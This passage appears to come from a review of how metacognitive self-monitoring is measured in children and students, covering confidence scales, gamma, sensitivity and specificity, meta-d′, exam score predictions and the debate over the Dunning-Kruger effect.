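In the study by Bayard and colleagues, a child's discrimination before the test correlated only .24 to .35 with discrimination afterwards. This is some evidence against adding prediction and evaluation together into a single measure of self-monitoring, even though each is unreliable alone. But the scores come from only 12 or 16 characters and are noisy, which lowers any correlation. The same kind of judgment correlated no more than .21 with itself a year later, so the low correlations between prediction and evaluation don't prove that they are separate skills.

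A better reason to keep the two scores separate is that they change under different conditions. As children grew older, their evaluation improved but their prediction did not change, in both arithmetic and memory. Training can do the reverse. Desoete gave some of 24 children with mathematics learning disabilities a short course in predicting. Afterwards they scored higher than the others on prediction, but not on evaluation or arithmetic. An average of the two scores would have shown about half of each change, and a teacher could not have told from it which skill had improved.

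In the training study, the trained children solved no more tasks than the others, so their higher prediction scores must have come from how they used the lights. They may have learned to spot the tasks they would get wrong. They may also have learned to click "absolutely sure" more often, which raises the score of any child who is right more often than not.

### When the prediction changes the work

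The computer version exists partly because children using the paper version calculated before predicting, even though their teachers had explicitly told them not to. Calculating early distorts both measurements. A child who has already worked out the sum is evaluating her answer rather than predicting, and her arithmetic score may improve because she then gets a second attempt. On the computer, children have to predict with a mouse click, which leaves less time to calculate, and the program can record how long each prediction took. A slow prediction suggests that the child was working out the answer.

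Even an honest prediction might affect how a child then solves the task. Desoete expects it to help, because a child who knows that a task is hard can slow down. It could also hurt, if a child who has just clicked "absolutely sure it will be wrong" hardly tries. In the word-pair experiment by Liu and colleagues, students remembered slightly fewer of the pairs they had rated. Desoete's training study can't show whether predicting helps or hurts in arithmetic. It compared children who had practiced predicting with children who had not, but both groups made predictions in the test, and with 24 children it could have detected only a large effect on arithmetic. A proper test would have some children solve the same tasks without predicting first.

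Nelson and Fyfe were concerned that rating an answer and asking for help could influence each other in a similar way, so they had children rate their certainty in one session and offered them hints on a matched set of problems in another. This works only if a child feels about as certain of each problem as of its match. A child who was unsure in the first session may have figured out the method by the second.

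By contrast, VisA (visualization and accuracy), a Dutch instrument for fifth-grade word problems, makes the prediction part of the work. Pupils read a problem, rate their confidence and give a reason for the rating, make a sketch that might help, solve the problem and rate their confidence again. Giving a reason and making a sketch are also ways of teaching pupils to solve word problems, so they may do better than they would on an ordinary test.

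### Three lights, four lights or two

In VisA, pupils rate their confidence with the colors of a traffic light. Green means that they are sure they can solve the problem, red that they are sure they can't, and orange that they are unsure. Green earns 1 point if the answer is right, and red earns 1 point if it is wrong. Orange always earns 0, so admitting doubt never raises the score, as with the accurate estimation score of Mirandola and colleagues. A sketch that shows how the quantities in the problem are related earns another point, and a partly useful one earns half a point. With four problems, the maximum is 12 points, 8 of them from the confidence ratings before and after solving.

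Thirty-nine pupils completed VisA and a separate test of 13 word problems, and the two scores correlated at .48. Ratings of how the pupils thought aloud while solving two other problems correlated slightly more strongly with the test (.57), and a questionnaire about their study habits was unrelated to it. Part of the .48 must again come from skill at word problems. VisA also adds predictions, sketches and postdictions into one total, so we can't tell which of the three is related to the test. Its reliability was .70, and its developers think two or three more problems would raise this to .80.

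To isolate the effect of scale length, researchers would need to give the same pupils scales of different lengths on comparable tasks. Nelson and Fyfe used a less direct method, rescoring their four-light scale as if it had only two lights. Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the results under the original EPA2000 key. The table compares each result with that of a child who has the same answers but always clicks the top light.

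| Scoring of the same answers | Children's actual lights | Top light every time |
|---|---|---|
| EPA2000 key (2, 1, 0, 0) | about 41% of the maximum | 47% |
| Nelson and Fyfe's key (1, .67, .33, 0) | 55% | 47% |
| Two lights, "right" or "wrong" | 57% | 47% |

The children score worse than someone who never thinks about her answers under the EPA2000 key, but clearly better under the other two keys. They chose "quite sure it is right" for 43% of the problems, and the EPA2000 key gives that rating at most half the points.

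The children's choice of light was somewhat informative about whether their answers were right, almost entirely because of the choice between "right" and "wrong". When they clicked either light for a wrong answer, the answer was wrong about four times in five. The choice between the two lights for a right answer was much less informative, since 56% of the answers under the top light were right and 49% of those under the next. Merging the lights into two would have kept most of this information, but children given only two lights might have used them differently. Some who said "quite sure" might have chosen "wrong" if they'd had to commit themselves, and the children in Rinne and Mazzocco's pilot made up a middle answer when they weren't offered one.

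Longer scales probably demand distinctions that young children can't yet make. Bayard and colleagues used a seven-point scale, but they note that telling "very unsure" from "unsure" and "somewhat unsure" remains difficult until the end of elementary school. Their measure of discrimination also depends on how much of the scale a child uses. A child who separates right from wrong answers perfectly but chooses only 6 and 7 gets a difference of 1 point, below the average of 1.32.

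Differences in scale also make studies hard to compare. Nelson and Fyfe compare their 55% with the 80% to 91% that Garrett and colleagues found among second- and third-graders, and conclude that children monitor themselves unusually badly on problems like 5 + 9 = 4 + __. They may be right, since their children were confident and wrong on 40% of the problems, compared with 14% for the second-graders in the other study. But Garrett and colleagues' children were solving place-value problems and, at least on the number-writing items, said only whether they were "sure" or "not sure" of their answers. Rescoring the 55% with two lights raises it by only two points, so the scale doesn't explain most of the gap. The most likely explanation is that the place-value problems were easier.

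## Known or unknown: the two-by-two table and the statistics drawn from it

Most of the information in Nelson and Fyfe's four lights came from the choice between "right" and "wrong". Tobias and Everson, two American educational psychologists, had already designed the knowledge monitoring assessment, which asks students only for a two-way choice. A student marks each word on a list as known or unknown before taking a test on the same words, so the marks are predictive judgments.

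In *Knowing What You Know and What You Don't*, Tobias and Everson (2002) counted 23 of their own studies of this ability. They wanted to know, among other things, whether it varies across school subjects and how it relates to academic ability.

In *Knowledge Monitoring Calibration*, Smith and Was (2014) gave a version of the test to American undergraduates in an educational psychology course. It had 50 words, 33 from the course textbook and 17 from general vocabulary. The test that followed offered five possible meanings for each word. Smith and Was deliberately didn't tell the students how to decide whether they knew a word. Some may have tried to recall its meaning, and others may have marked it "known" because it looked familiar.

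Each word ends up in one of four cells. Meteorologists sort forecasts and weather into the same kind of table.

| | Right on the test | Wrong on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "known" | A: hits | B: false alarms |
| Marked "unknown" | C: misses | D: correct rejections |

The judgment matches the outcome in cells A and D. A "miss" here is a word that the student got right after saying she didn't know it.

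### Four ways to sum up four cells

Researchers have drawn many statistics from this table. Four of them come up again and again:

- G index, or Hamann coefficient = (A + D − B − C) ÷ (A + B + C + D)
- Gamma = (A × D − B × C) ÷ (A × D + B × C)
- Sensitivity = A ÷ (A + C)
- Specificity = D ÷ (B + D)

G is the share of judgments that match minus the share that don't, so it runs from −1 to +1. If uncertain answers count toward the total number of items but as neither matches nor mismatches, G plus 1 equals the Leuven researchers' average score, in which each item scores 2, 1 or 0 points. G therefore shares that score's fault of depending mostly on accuracy.

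Gamma measures discrimination by comparing the student's marks on every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. A × D is the number of pairs in which she marked the right answer "known" and the wrong one "unknown", and B × C is the number in which she did the reverse. Pairs with the same mark on both answers are not counted. Gamma is +1 if all the remaining pairs are of the first kind and −1 if they are all of the second.

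Sensitivity and specificity come from medicine, where sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. In the assessment, sensitivity is the share of right answers the student had marked "known", and specificity is the share of wrong answers she had marked "unknown".

Ana and Ben judged their sums after solving them, but the formulas work the same way if "correct" stands for "known" and "incorrect" for "unknown".

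| | Ana, "don't know" dropped | Ana, "don't know" counted as "unknown" | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells A, B, C, D | 13, 3, 0, 2 | 13, 3, 1, 3 | 16, 4, 0, 0 |
| G | .67 | .60 | .60 |
| Gamma | 1 | .86 | undefined |
| Sensitivity | 1 | .93 | 1 |
| Specificity | .40 | .50 | 0 |

Ana is ahead of Ben on G, as on the share of matches, only if her uncertain answers are left out. Specificity differs between the two pupils however those answers are treated, and a teacher who wants pupils to recheck their doubtful work would look at specificity. When "don't know" counts as "unknown", Ana's specificity rises because she has now caught three of her six errors instead of two of five. Her gamma falls because her other "don't know" was on a right answer.

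### What an empty cell does to gamma

Ana's gamma is perfect even though, with the uncertain answers dropped, she missed three of her five errors. Her gamma is 1 because she never marked a right answer "incorrect", which leaves cell C empty and makes B × C zero. Her 13 right and 5 wrong answers form 65 right-wrong pairs, but she gave both answers the same mark in 39 of them, so gamma is calculated from the other 26.

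For Ben, no pairs remain, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. If he had marked just one of his four wrong answers "incorrect", his gamma would be the maximum, +1, and his G would be .70. If he had instead marked just one of his right answers "incorrect", his gamma would be the minimum, −1, and his G would be .50.

Statisticians often deal with empty cells by adding half an item to each cell. That would give Ana a gamma of .90 and Ben one of .57, which is rather high given that Ben made the same judgment all twenty times.

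Researchers more often exclude people who never vary their judgments. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, excluded 18 of the 120 students in one experiment for making the same prediction for every item. Such people are an important group in any study of self-knowledge, and a researcher who relies on gamma will learn nothing about them.

Smith and Was recommend reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside or instead of gamma, partly for this reason. Ben's specificity of 0 makes sense, since he recognized none of his errors. Both statistics can also be undefined, though less often. Specificity is undefined for a pupil with no wrong answers, and sensitivity is undefined for a pupil with no right answers.

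### Which statistics predicted the final exam

Smith and Was gave their word test in the first two weeks of the course and compared the results with scores on a 100-point final exam at least 13 weeks later. They had complete data for 361 students. Gamma alone accounted for 7% of the variation in exam scores. Sensitivity and specificity together accounted for 12% (reported as 9% elsewhere in the paper), and all three measures for 13%.

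When Smith and Was used sensitivity and specificity as a pair, only sensitivity made a significant difference. Students whose sensitivity was .10 higher scored about 2.8 points higher on the exam. When they added gamma, it became the only significant predictor, but they advise against reading anything into this because the three statistics overlap so heavily. The overlap is complete, in fact, because gamma can be worked out from the other two. If *s* is sensitivity and *t* is specificity,

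gamma = (*s* + *t* − 1) ÷ (1 − *s* − *t* + 2*st*).

Smith and Was recommend using either gamma or the other pair in an analysis, but not all three.

They had expected specificity to matter more, since a student who notices what she doesn't know can study it. They offer two explanations for the opposite result. Students who recognize what they already know may waste less time studying it, or they may be better at taking tests.

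A simpler explanation is that sensitivity partly measures vocabulary. Suppose two students know exactly which of the 50 words they know and guess the rest. With five options per word, they guess one in five correctly. One student knows 40 words and guesses 2 more, so her sensitivity is 40 out of 42, or .95. The other knows 10 words and guesses 8 more, so his is 10 out of 18, or .56. Both have a specificity of 1, because neither marked a word "known" and then got it wrong. Both judge their own knowledge perfectly, but the regression would put them about 11 exam points apart. Two-thirds of the words came from the course textbook, so students who knew more of them at the start may well have done better at the end. The regressions did not test this, because they left out the number of words each student got right.

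Smith and Was's teaching advice also fits their result badly. They suggest helping students tell words they know from words that only seem familiar. But a familiar word that the student can't define falls in cell B, which affects specificity but not sensitivity. So the training would improve specificity, which did not predict exam performance.

### One threshold or two abilities

Sensitivity and specificity correlated at −.53 among these students, so those who recognized more of what they knew tended to recognize less of what they didn't. Smith and Was think that students differ in how familiar a word has to be before they call it known. Ana's two "don't know" answers show how moving this threshold can change both measures while her knowledge and doubts stay the same. If she had called them "correct", her sensitivity would be 1 and her specificity .33. If she had called them "incorrect",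 her sensitivity would be .93 and her specificity .50.

Smith and Was nevertheless conclude that sensitivity and specificity reflect two distinct mental mechanisms, but the negative correlation between the two measures would also appear in a class of students who were all equally good at telling known words from unknown ones if some were more inclined to say "known".

The idea of two mechanisms comes from Schraw, Kuch and Gutierrez (2013), in *Measure for Measure*. They calculated ten measures from the two-by-two table, belonging to five families, on the same data. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a few underlying quantities can account for many different scores, to compare solutions with one, two and five quantities. The solution with two fitted best. These two quantities corresponded to sensitivity and specificity, were unrelated to each other, and explained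 between 91% and 99% of the variation in each of the other eight measures. Schraw, Kuch and Gutierrez concluded that no single measure captures everything in people's judgments.

This conclusion is sound, but much of the result follows from arithmetic. Apart from the number of items, accuracy, sensitivity (*s*) and specificity (*t*) determine the whole table, so any statistic drawn from its four cells must be some combination of these three, however the student makes the judgments. Gamma depends only on sensitivity and specificity, and G is 2 × (accuracy × *s* + (1 − accuracy) × *t*) − 1. Schraw, Kuch and Gutierrez leave the psychological explanation open, writing that people may use separate processes to judge their right and wrong answers, or that monitoring may be too complex for a single number.

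A year later, in *Exploring a Three-Level Model of Calibration Accuracy*, Schraw, Kuch and colleagues (2014) tried again with undergraduates, who took three 15-item tests (vocabulary, probability and paper folding) and said after each item whether they had got it right. This time they compared five statistics and preferred a model with a third factor above the other two, a single general ability to discriminate. This is closer to the idea of one ability and a movable threshold.

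Rutherford (2017), in *The measurement of calibration in real contexts*, tested the measures on classroom data from elementary pupils who had used a digital mathematics curriculum for a year. Once Rutherford had allowed for the pupils' results at the start of the year, the measures differed little in how well they predicted results at the end. Sensitivity and specificity together did better than any single measure, as in the 2013 study. But the pupils' judgments did not follow the patterns that simulation studies assume, and gaps in the data, which may well be common in classrooms, made some popular measures hard to calculate.

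### Lucky guesses and false correlations

Any of these statistics might reflect what people know more than how well they judge their own knowledge. The simplest case is a score that includes the test result. Some researchers ignore the sign of a person's bias and call its size "absolute accuracy". Hu and colleagues warn that this measure produces a false correlation between self-knowledge and ability. If everyone in a class predicts 80%, a student who scores 75% will seem to judge herself well and one who scores 40% will seem to judge herself poorly, although both made the same prediction.

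Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022), whose argument Hu and colleagues take up, found that when people can guess, discrimination still has the problem it was supposed to avoid. They simulated test takers who were equally good at telling known items from unknown ones but who knew different amounts. When a guess could never be right, gamma was the same for all of them. When a guess had a one-in-four or one-in-two chance of being right, gamma rose with knowledge. A student who rightly says she is unsure and then guesses correctly has given a low rating to a right answer, which lowers her gamma, and weak students guess more often. In one example, two students can tell exactly which answers they know on a ten-question test with four options per question. The one who knows two answers gets an average gamma of .6, and the one who knows six gets .9.

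Vuorre and Metcalfe then looked at six experiments in which American eighth-graders and undergraduates had solved four-option mathematics problems and rated their confidence. Students who solved more problems also had better discrimination, but the relation was no stronger than the simulation would produce from guessing alone, except perhaps in one experiment. The simulation assumes that people guess at random, which some researchers dispute. But in these data, the weakest third of the students got 24.6% of their least confident answers right, almost exactly the 25% expected by chance.

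Vuorre and Metcalfe also tested the explanation directly. A hundred adults answered 120 general knowledge questions, typing some of the answers and choosing others from two options. Their discrimination was lower when they chose from two options, and it went up with the number of questions they got right. When they typed their answers, it was almost unrelated to how much they knew. Vuorre and Metcalfe advise caution about any correlation between performance and discrimination if people could have guessed. The version of Tobias and Everson's assessment that Smith and Was used allows guessing.

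### Are good learners good judges of themselves?

Hu and colleagues followed this advice and collected only studies in which people had to recall the answers. They found 43 experiments with open data, in which 2,406 people studied words, word pairs or pictures, predicted how well they would remember each one, and then took a test. They calculated gamma for each person (which they abbreviate as G, though it isn't the G index). In 31 experiments, those who remembered more had lower gammas. The average correlation was −.10.

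To check that the link between learning and discrimination didn't come from using the same test results twice, researchers measured the two in separate tasks. 102 students answered questions about paintings they had studied, then, in the other task, learned Swahili words and predicted whether they would remember each one. The correlation between the painting scores and gamma on the Swahili words was −.23. But with 20 words and only two possible judgments, many of the gammas were +1 or −1, as expected from the empty-cell problem. A preregistered study of 481 adults used 30 words and a scale from 0 to 100, which makes extreme values less common, and found a correlation of −.27. However, its ability score and gamma came from the same test.

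Hu and colleagues attribute good learners' lower gammas to underconfidence. When they sorted each person's items by rating, good learners remembered more of the items they had expected to forget. This shows where the lower gammas come from, but it is partly true by definition, since remembering an item rated low tends to reduce gamma. It doesn't explain why good learners underrate those items. Hu and colleagues mention that good learners may be putting their mental effort into learning and have less to spare for judging.

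In the study with 481 adults, better learners judged themselves with less bias but slightly worse discrimination. The quarter who remembered least overestimated their results by an average of 32 points, while the quarter who remembered most underestimated theirs by 13. The better learners' advantage on bias may be due to the false correlation. The title *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* gives the discrimination result a lot of weight, but a correlation of −.10 accounts for about 1% of the differences between people. The more defensible conclusion is that learning ability is a very weak predictor of discrimination when people can't guess.

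Hu and colleagues suggest that strong students may also need help in recognizing what they know. They add that such help could backfire, because doubt about hard material may make these students work on it. They call for research before anyone tries it.

### Comparing a person with an ideal observer

Free-response tests prevent lucky guesses, but many experiments need a choice between two answers. For these, Maniscalco and Lau proposed meta-d′, a measure based on signal detection theory, which is a mathematical model of how people make decisions from noisy information.

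Suppose a woman looks briefly at a grid of X's and O's and has to say which letter is more common. The theory treats her impression as a single number that varies from one look to the next but tends to be above zero when there are more X's and below zero when there are more O's. She answers "X" if the number is above zero and "O" if it is below. d′ is the distance between the average for grids with more X's and the average for grids with more O's, measured in standard deviations of this variation. If she has no preference for either letter, she will be right 84% of the time when d′ is 2 and 69% of the time when d′ is 1.

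An observer can base her confidence on the same impression that she used to choose her answer, because an impression far from zero in either direction is seldom wrong. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who says "sure" whenever the impression is more than one standard deviation from zero will be sure of 59% of her right answers and 14% of her wrong ones. In the two-by-two table, this gives a sensitivity of .59 and a specificity of .86.

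Now suppose the real woman also gets 84% right, but is sure of 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones. Her confidence is less informative than it could have been. To calculate meta-d′, a researcher asks how large d′ would have to be for an ideal observer to produce her pattern of confidence. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1, using the same rule for saying "sure", would be sure of 45% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Her meta-d′ is therefore 1, half her actual d′. Dividing one by the other gives a figure called the M-Ratio, here 0.5. (With more than two levels of confidence, a computer finds the value that fits best.)

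Dividing meta-d′ by d′ is meant to remove the effect of performance. Someone given easier grids will have a higher d′ and a higher meta-d′, but if their self-knowledge is the same, the ratio should not change.

### How well the correction works

Rahnev, in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), tested 17 measures on existing data from six experiments in which people chose between two answers about something they saw. Rahnev first altered a small share of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point after right answers and raising them by one point after wrong ones. All 17 measures dropped, so they all respond to the link between confidence and accuracy.

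Rahnev then compared the measures on harder and easier trials. The table gives the size of the change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between averages in units of the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column shows how well people's scores on different days agreed, based on 400 trials a day, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Measure | Change on easier trials | Agreement between days |
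|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | .71 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | .71 |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 1.81 | .75 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | .47 |
| M-Ratio (meta-d′ ÷ d′) | −0.18 | .42 |
| Gamma ÷ the gamma of an ideal observer | −0.11 | .30 |

Gamma, meta-d′ and the difference in average confidence all rise greatly when the task gets easier. Bayard and colleagues used the difference in average confidence to follow children's development, so this effect adds to the doubt about how much of the children's improvement was due to better memory. Dividing each measure by the value an ideal observer would achieve removes nearly all of the effect, while subtracting that value overcorrects.

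Rahnev compared easy and hard trials in two-choice tasks, where guesses are often right, whereas Hu and colleagues compared people who had to recall the answers, and found that gamma was slightly lower in those who remembered more. These differences may explain why the two gamma results seem to conflict.

The measures that hold up best against changes in difficulty are the least repeatable. Within a single session, almost any measure gives consistent results with 100 trials, but none does with 50. Agreement between days for the M-Ratio was only .42 with 400 trials and .16 with 50. Gamma and meta-d′ did better, but Rahnev suspects that this is partly or wholly because performance itself is stable (.84 for d′). These between-day figures all come from one experiment with 70 people, so they need repeating.

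Average confidence was the most stable measure Rahnev tested, with day-to-day reliability above .86 no matter how few trials were used. People seem to have a fairly fixed general level of confidence, which is much easier to measure than how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

Rahnev finds no perfect measure and recommends keeping the M-Ratio as the default, checked against others. One of these, meta-noise, estimates how much random error enters a person's confidence after the decision. Rahnev also advises researchers to

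- choose fairly easy tasks, because the M-Ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero
- keep the difficulty constant, because mixing easy and hard trials inflates the scores
- collect at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 to compare individuals
- avoid measures that subtract d′ instead of dividing by it
- avoid assuming that an M-Ratio below 1 means the person has lost information between deciding and judging.

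Few teachers could follow this advice. Ana and Ben would each have to fill in five sheets of 20 sums to reach the minimum, or twenty sheets for a fair comparison between them, and each sum would have to offer two answers to choose from. Even then, Rahnev's analysis would have left Ben out, because it excluded anyone who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of the trials.

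## Guessing one's own exam score before and after the exam

Any teacher can print "What score do you expect?" on the cover of an exam. The signed error is the student's estimate minus the actual score, so it is positive if the student overestimated. The absolute error is the size of that difference.

Suppose four students estimate 80, 75, 70 and 75 points and score 60, 70, 85 and 85. Their signed errors are +20, +5, −15 and −10, which average zero even though every student misjudged their score. The average absolute error is 12.5 points. It measures how far off the estimates were but not whether the students tended to expect too much or too little, so a researcher needs both figures.

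Scoring students on absolute error also favors guessing the median of the scores they think possible, rather than the average. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that the exam will cover the topic she revised, in which case she will get 18 of 20, and a 40% chance that it won't, in which case she will get 8. Her average expected score is 14, but she can expect to be off by 4.8 questions if she guesses 14 and by only 4 if she guesses 18, the median. Squared error favors the average, so two students with the same beliefs can reasonably give different estimates.

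Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, describe a college course in which students earned one to four extra points on each of three exams, depending on how closely they estimated their scores. The reward improved accuracy only among lower-achieving students. It also gave students who had predicted a low score a small incentive not to exceed it.

### Estimates on both sides of a test

Weinstein's *Can Students Accurately Evaluate their own Test Performance?* describes the best-known classroom study, by Hacker, Bol, Horgan and Rakow (2000). Undergraduates in an educational psychology course estimated their scores before and after each of three multiple-choice exams in one semester. The course stressed accurate self-assessment. A week before each exam, the students took a practice test and discussed why their earlier estimates might have been wrong. The teachers encouraged them to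 mark the practice test themselves.

Students' postdictions were more accurate than their predictions. The weakest students predicted scores up to 30% too high, and only a small group at the bottom was still badly wrong after taking the exam. By the second exam, the stronger students had lowered their predictions, making them about as accurate as their postdictions, while the weaker students stayed too optimistic. No group's postdictions improved over the semester. Students who did badly on one exam did not study longer for the next, which may help explain why the instruction had so little effect.

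Erickson and Heit (2015), in *Metacognition and confidence*, compared students' estimates of their scores across school subjects. Their first study had 40 Californian high school students, most of whom had failed mathematics the year before. Each took 15-question tests in biology, literature and mathematics, with five options per question, and estimated the number of right answers before and after each test. Across the three tests they predicted 62%, scored 43% and afterwards estimated 48%. In the second study, 46 undergraduates took tests made from old college admission questions. They predicted 51%, scored 40% and afterwards estimated 36%.

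The signed error therefore shrank from +19 to +5 points in the first study and went from +11 to −4 in the second. Lucky guesses may explain why the undergraduates underestimated their scores after the exam. If each question has five options, a student who can solve 3 of 15 questions and guesses the other 12 will get about 5 right on average, but she may count only the 3 she solved.

Mathematics produced the most overconfidence in both studies, although Erickson and Heit had thought that students who fear the subject might underestimate themselves in it. The undergraduates did report a lot of anxiety about mathematics (73 on a scale from 23 to 115). The table compares overconfidence in mathematics with the average for the other two subjects, calculated from the published overall figures.

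| Students and subject | Predicted | Scored | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school, mathematics | 62.0% | 38.9% | +23.1 |
| High school, biology and literature | 61.6% | 45.1% | +16.5 |
| College, mathematics | 52.8% | 28.3% | +24.5 |
| College, biology and literature | 50.6% | 46.5% | +4.1 |

Students predicted almost the same scores for mathematics as for the other subjects, so nearly all of the extra overconfidence in mathematics comes from lower scores. Erickson and Heit warn against reading too much into the college comparison for this reason. They also point out that the College Board had rated the college mathematics questions easy, but the error is calculated from the students' scores, and the students found the questions hard.

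In the first study, students who predicted higher mathematics scores tended to get them (a correlation of .56, compared with .10 for literature). This correlation compares students with each other, so it does not measure discrimination. It does show that students can greatly overestimate their scores as a group while their predictions still give a fair idea of who will do best.

### Eleven questions and 2,832 sixth-graders

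Başokçu and Güzel (2022), in *Beyond counting the correct responses*, collected score estimates for a whole test and judgments about each question from the same pupils. Sixth-graders in Izmir, Turkey, took an 11-question mathematics test modeled on the international PISA test. They looked through the questions briefly and predicted their score. For each question, they said whether they thought they could solve it, answered it either way, and rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. At the end they estimated their score again. The average score was only 3.34.

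| Pupils, by score | Average score | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.53 | 2.69 | 4.85 | +1.16 | +3.32 |
| 3 or 4 | 3.44 | 3.12 | 5.29 | −0.32 | +1.85 |
| 5 or more | 5.58 | 3.88 | 5.68 | −1.70 | +0.10 |

Before the test, the average prediction was about 3.16, within 0.2 of the average score, because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. Başokçu and Güzel write that the pupils slightly overestimated themselves, but their group averages give a slight underestimate. The average absolute error must have been at least 0.9 of a question, because each group's average absolute error is at least as large as the gap between its average prediction and its average score.

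All three groups in the table raised their estimates by about two questions after the test, which brought the high scorers to the right number and took the others further from it. Başokçu and Güzel conclude that the high scorers corrected their predictions because they had monitored their answers better while working, but the similar increases suggest that the high scorers' improvement was a coincidence. The gap between the lowest and highest groups' estimates also shrank from 1.19 questions before the test to 0.83 after it, so the pupils do not seem to have learned much about their own scores by taking the test. About a third of them did not give a second estimate.

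High scorers' confidence in individual answers was a better guide to which answers were right. Başokçu and Güzel measured this discrimination with a signal detection statistic that is zero when confidence carries no information about which answers are right. It averaged .15 in the lowest-scoring group, .27 in the middle group and .42 in the highest. These averages cover only the 551 pupils who filled in everything. Seven of the eleven questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses may have lowered the weak pupils' figures, as in Vuorre and Metcalfe's simulation. Başokçu and Güzel did not test whether, among pupils with the same score, those with better discrimination estimated their scores more accurately.

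### When everyone predicts 75

In Hu and colleagues' class, where everyone makes the same prediction, both signed and absolute errors are misleading. If every student predicts 75, a student who scores 50 has a signed error of +25 and counts as overconfident, while one who scores 95 has a signed error of −20 and counts as underconfident, though neither used any knowledge of their own ability.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever estimates rise more slowly than scores. If

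estimate = *a* + *b* × score,

then signed error = *a* − (1 − *b*) × score. The error gets smaller as the score goes up unless *b* is 1 or more, which would require students to know very precisely where they stand. Somewhere on the scale the error passes through zero. On a hard test that point may lie above almost everyone's score, so that even the best students look overconfident, as Erickson and Heit found in mathematics. On an easy test it may lie near the bottom, and most of the class will look underconfident.

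*Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* (Serra and DeMarree, 2016) reports on real students who came close to matching this class. In the last two weeks of a semester, 485 American psychology students gave the grade they realistically wanted on the final exam and the grade they expected. The last column shows what the errors would have been if every student had predicted 87, the average prediction.

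| Exam score group | Wanted | Predicted | Scored | Signed error | Error if all predicted 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 | 90.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 | +25.8 | +28.6 |
| 70s | 89.9 | 84.9 | 75.4 | +9.5 | +11.6 |
| 80s | 91.3 | 87.2 | 84.1 | +3.1 | +2.9 |
| 90 and over | 93.5 | 90.9 | 94.2 | −3.3 | −7.2 |

Scores rose by 36 points from the bottom group to the top, but predictions rose by only 7. The students' predictions followed the grade they wanted much more closely than the one they got. In a regression that included both, students who wanted 10 points more predicted 7.6 points more, while students who scored 10 points more predicted only 1.1 points more. Serra and DeMarree take this as a sign of wishful thinking. However, the questions about the wanted and predicted grades were next to each other, so some students may have just kept their answers consistent.

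Students were better at predicting their grade for the whole course, which was mostly settled by then. Those who finished with 70 or less predicted 75.5, and those who finished with 90 or more predicted 91.1. Students seem to have used information about themselves when they had it.

Luck produces the pattern too. Suppose everyone in a class can solve 70% of the questions in the subject, knows it, and predicts a score of 14 on a 20-question exam. By chance alone, nearly a quarter will get 12 or fewer and nearly a quarter will get 16 or more. A researcher who sorts them by score will find the bottom group overconfident and the top group underconfident, even though every student knew their own ability.

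### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999, Kruger and Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humor overestimated themselves most. They proposed that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice it. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect, or "unskilled and unaware". All the studies above show at least that the lowest scorers overestimated their scores.

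According to the website Replication Index, critics reply that this pattern is a statistical necessity, because unless people know their performance perfectly, low performers are bound to overestimate it and high performers to underestimate it. For example, suppose a computer gives each person a random rank from 0 to 100 and a separate random guess at that rank. The bottom quarter will have an average rank of 12.5 and an average guess of 50, so they will seem to overrate themselves by 37.5 places. The top quarter will seem to underrate themselves by the same amount.

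Patrick McKnight, a psychologist, taught the Dunning-Kruger effect to his students as a warning, according to an article from McGill University. After reproducing the work of one critic, Nuhfer, in different software, he concluded that the effect came from the way researchers measure it.

The overestimates are real despite the random example. A student who expects 84 and gets 58 is off by 26 points, and may have studied too little because of it. But the pattern doesn't show whether she is worse at judging herself than a student who expected 91 and got 94. Both may have started from the same hopeful guess in the high eighties, which happened to be nearly right for one of them.

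If a lack of ability makes people poor judges of themselves, the self-estimates of less able people should be more scattered around the general trend, as well as too high. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested for this extra scatter in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* by comparing people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results. They found about equal scatter at every level of ability.

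Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects that this result probably depends on how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the self-estimates. People had rated their intelligence in comparison with others, and the ratings were turned into IQ points on a linear scale. But IQ scores follow a bell curve, so equal steps in rank are not equal steps in IQ. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile adds about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 85th to the 95th adds about 9. A linear conversion gives both moves the same value, which changes the scatter at the ends of the scale, where the test has to detect it. The objection undercuts this evidence against the effect but is not evidence for it.

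A second criticism concerns luck. According to a reply to the critics in The Psychologist, McIntosh and Della Sala complain that the typical study "double-dips", using one test result both to sort people by skill and to calculate their error. Researchers avoided this with ninety introductory psychology students, whom they grouped by their other marks in the course. The bottom third still overestimated their final exam scores by 9.5% beforehand and 7.7% afterwards, the middle third by 5.3% and 2.1%, and the top third were fairly accurate. Bad luck on the day of the exam can't explain this, although nearly identical predictions from all ninety students still could.

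The critics have a harder time explaining away the postdictions. After taking the exam, the middle third of students cut the error in their estimates by more than half, while the bottom third cut theirs by less than a fifth. This is what one would expect if weak students failed to notice their mistakes. But in *Battling Unawareness of One's Test Performance*, which followed 248 students, those who failed the final test lowered their estimates afterward by twice as much as those who passed.

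Weak students could also notice errors as well as strong students do and still guess their scores less accurately, because they make more errors. Someone who never notices a mistake will overestimate a score of 90% by 10 points and a score of 50% by 50 points. Replication Index gives this reasoning as part of the psychological explanation, and adds that a person who gets everything right can only err by guessing too low.

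*Grade prediction in the middle east* reports that poor performers inflated their grade predictions but were less confident in them than good performers were in theirs. If that is right, "unaware" is too strong a word for weak students, and one who predicts an 80 may be hoping for that score more than expecting it.

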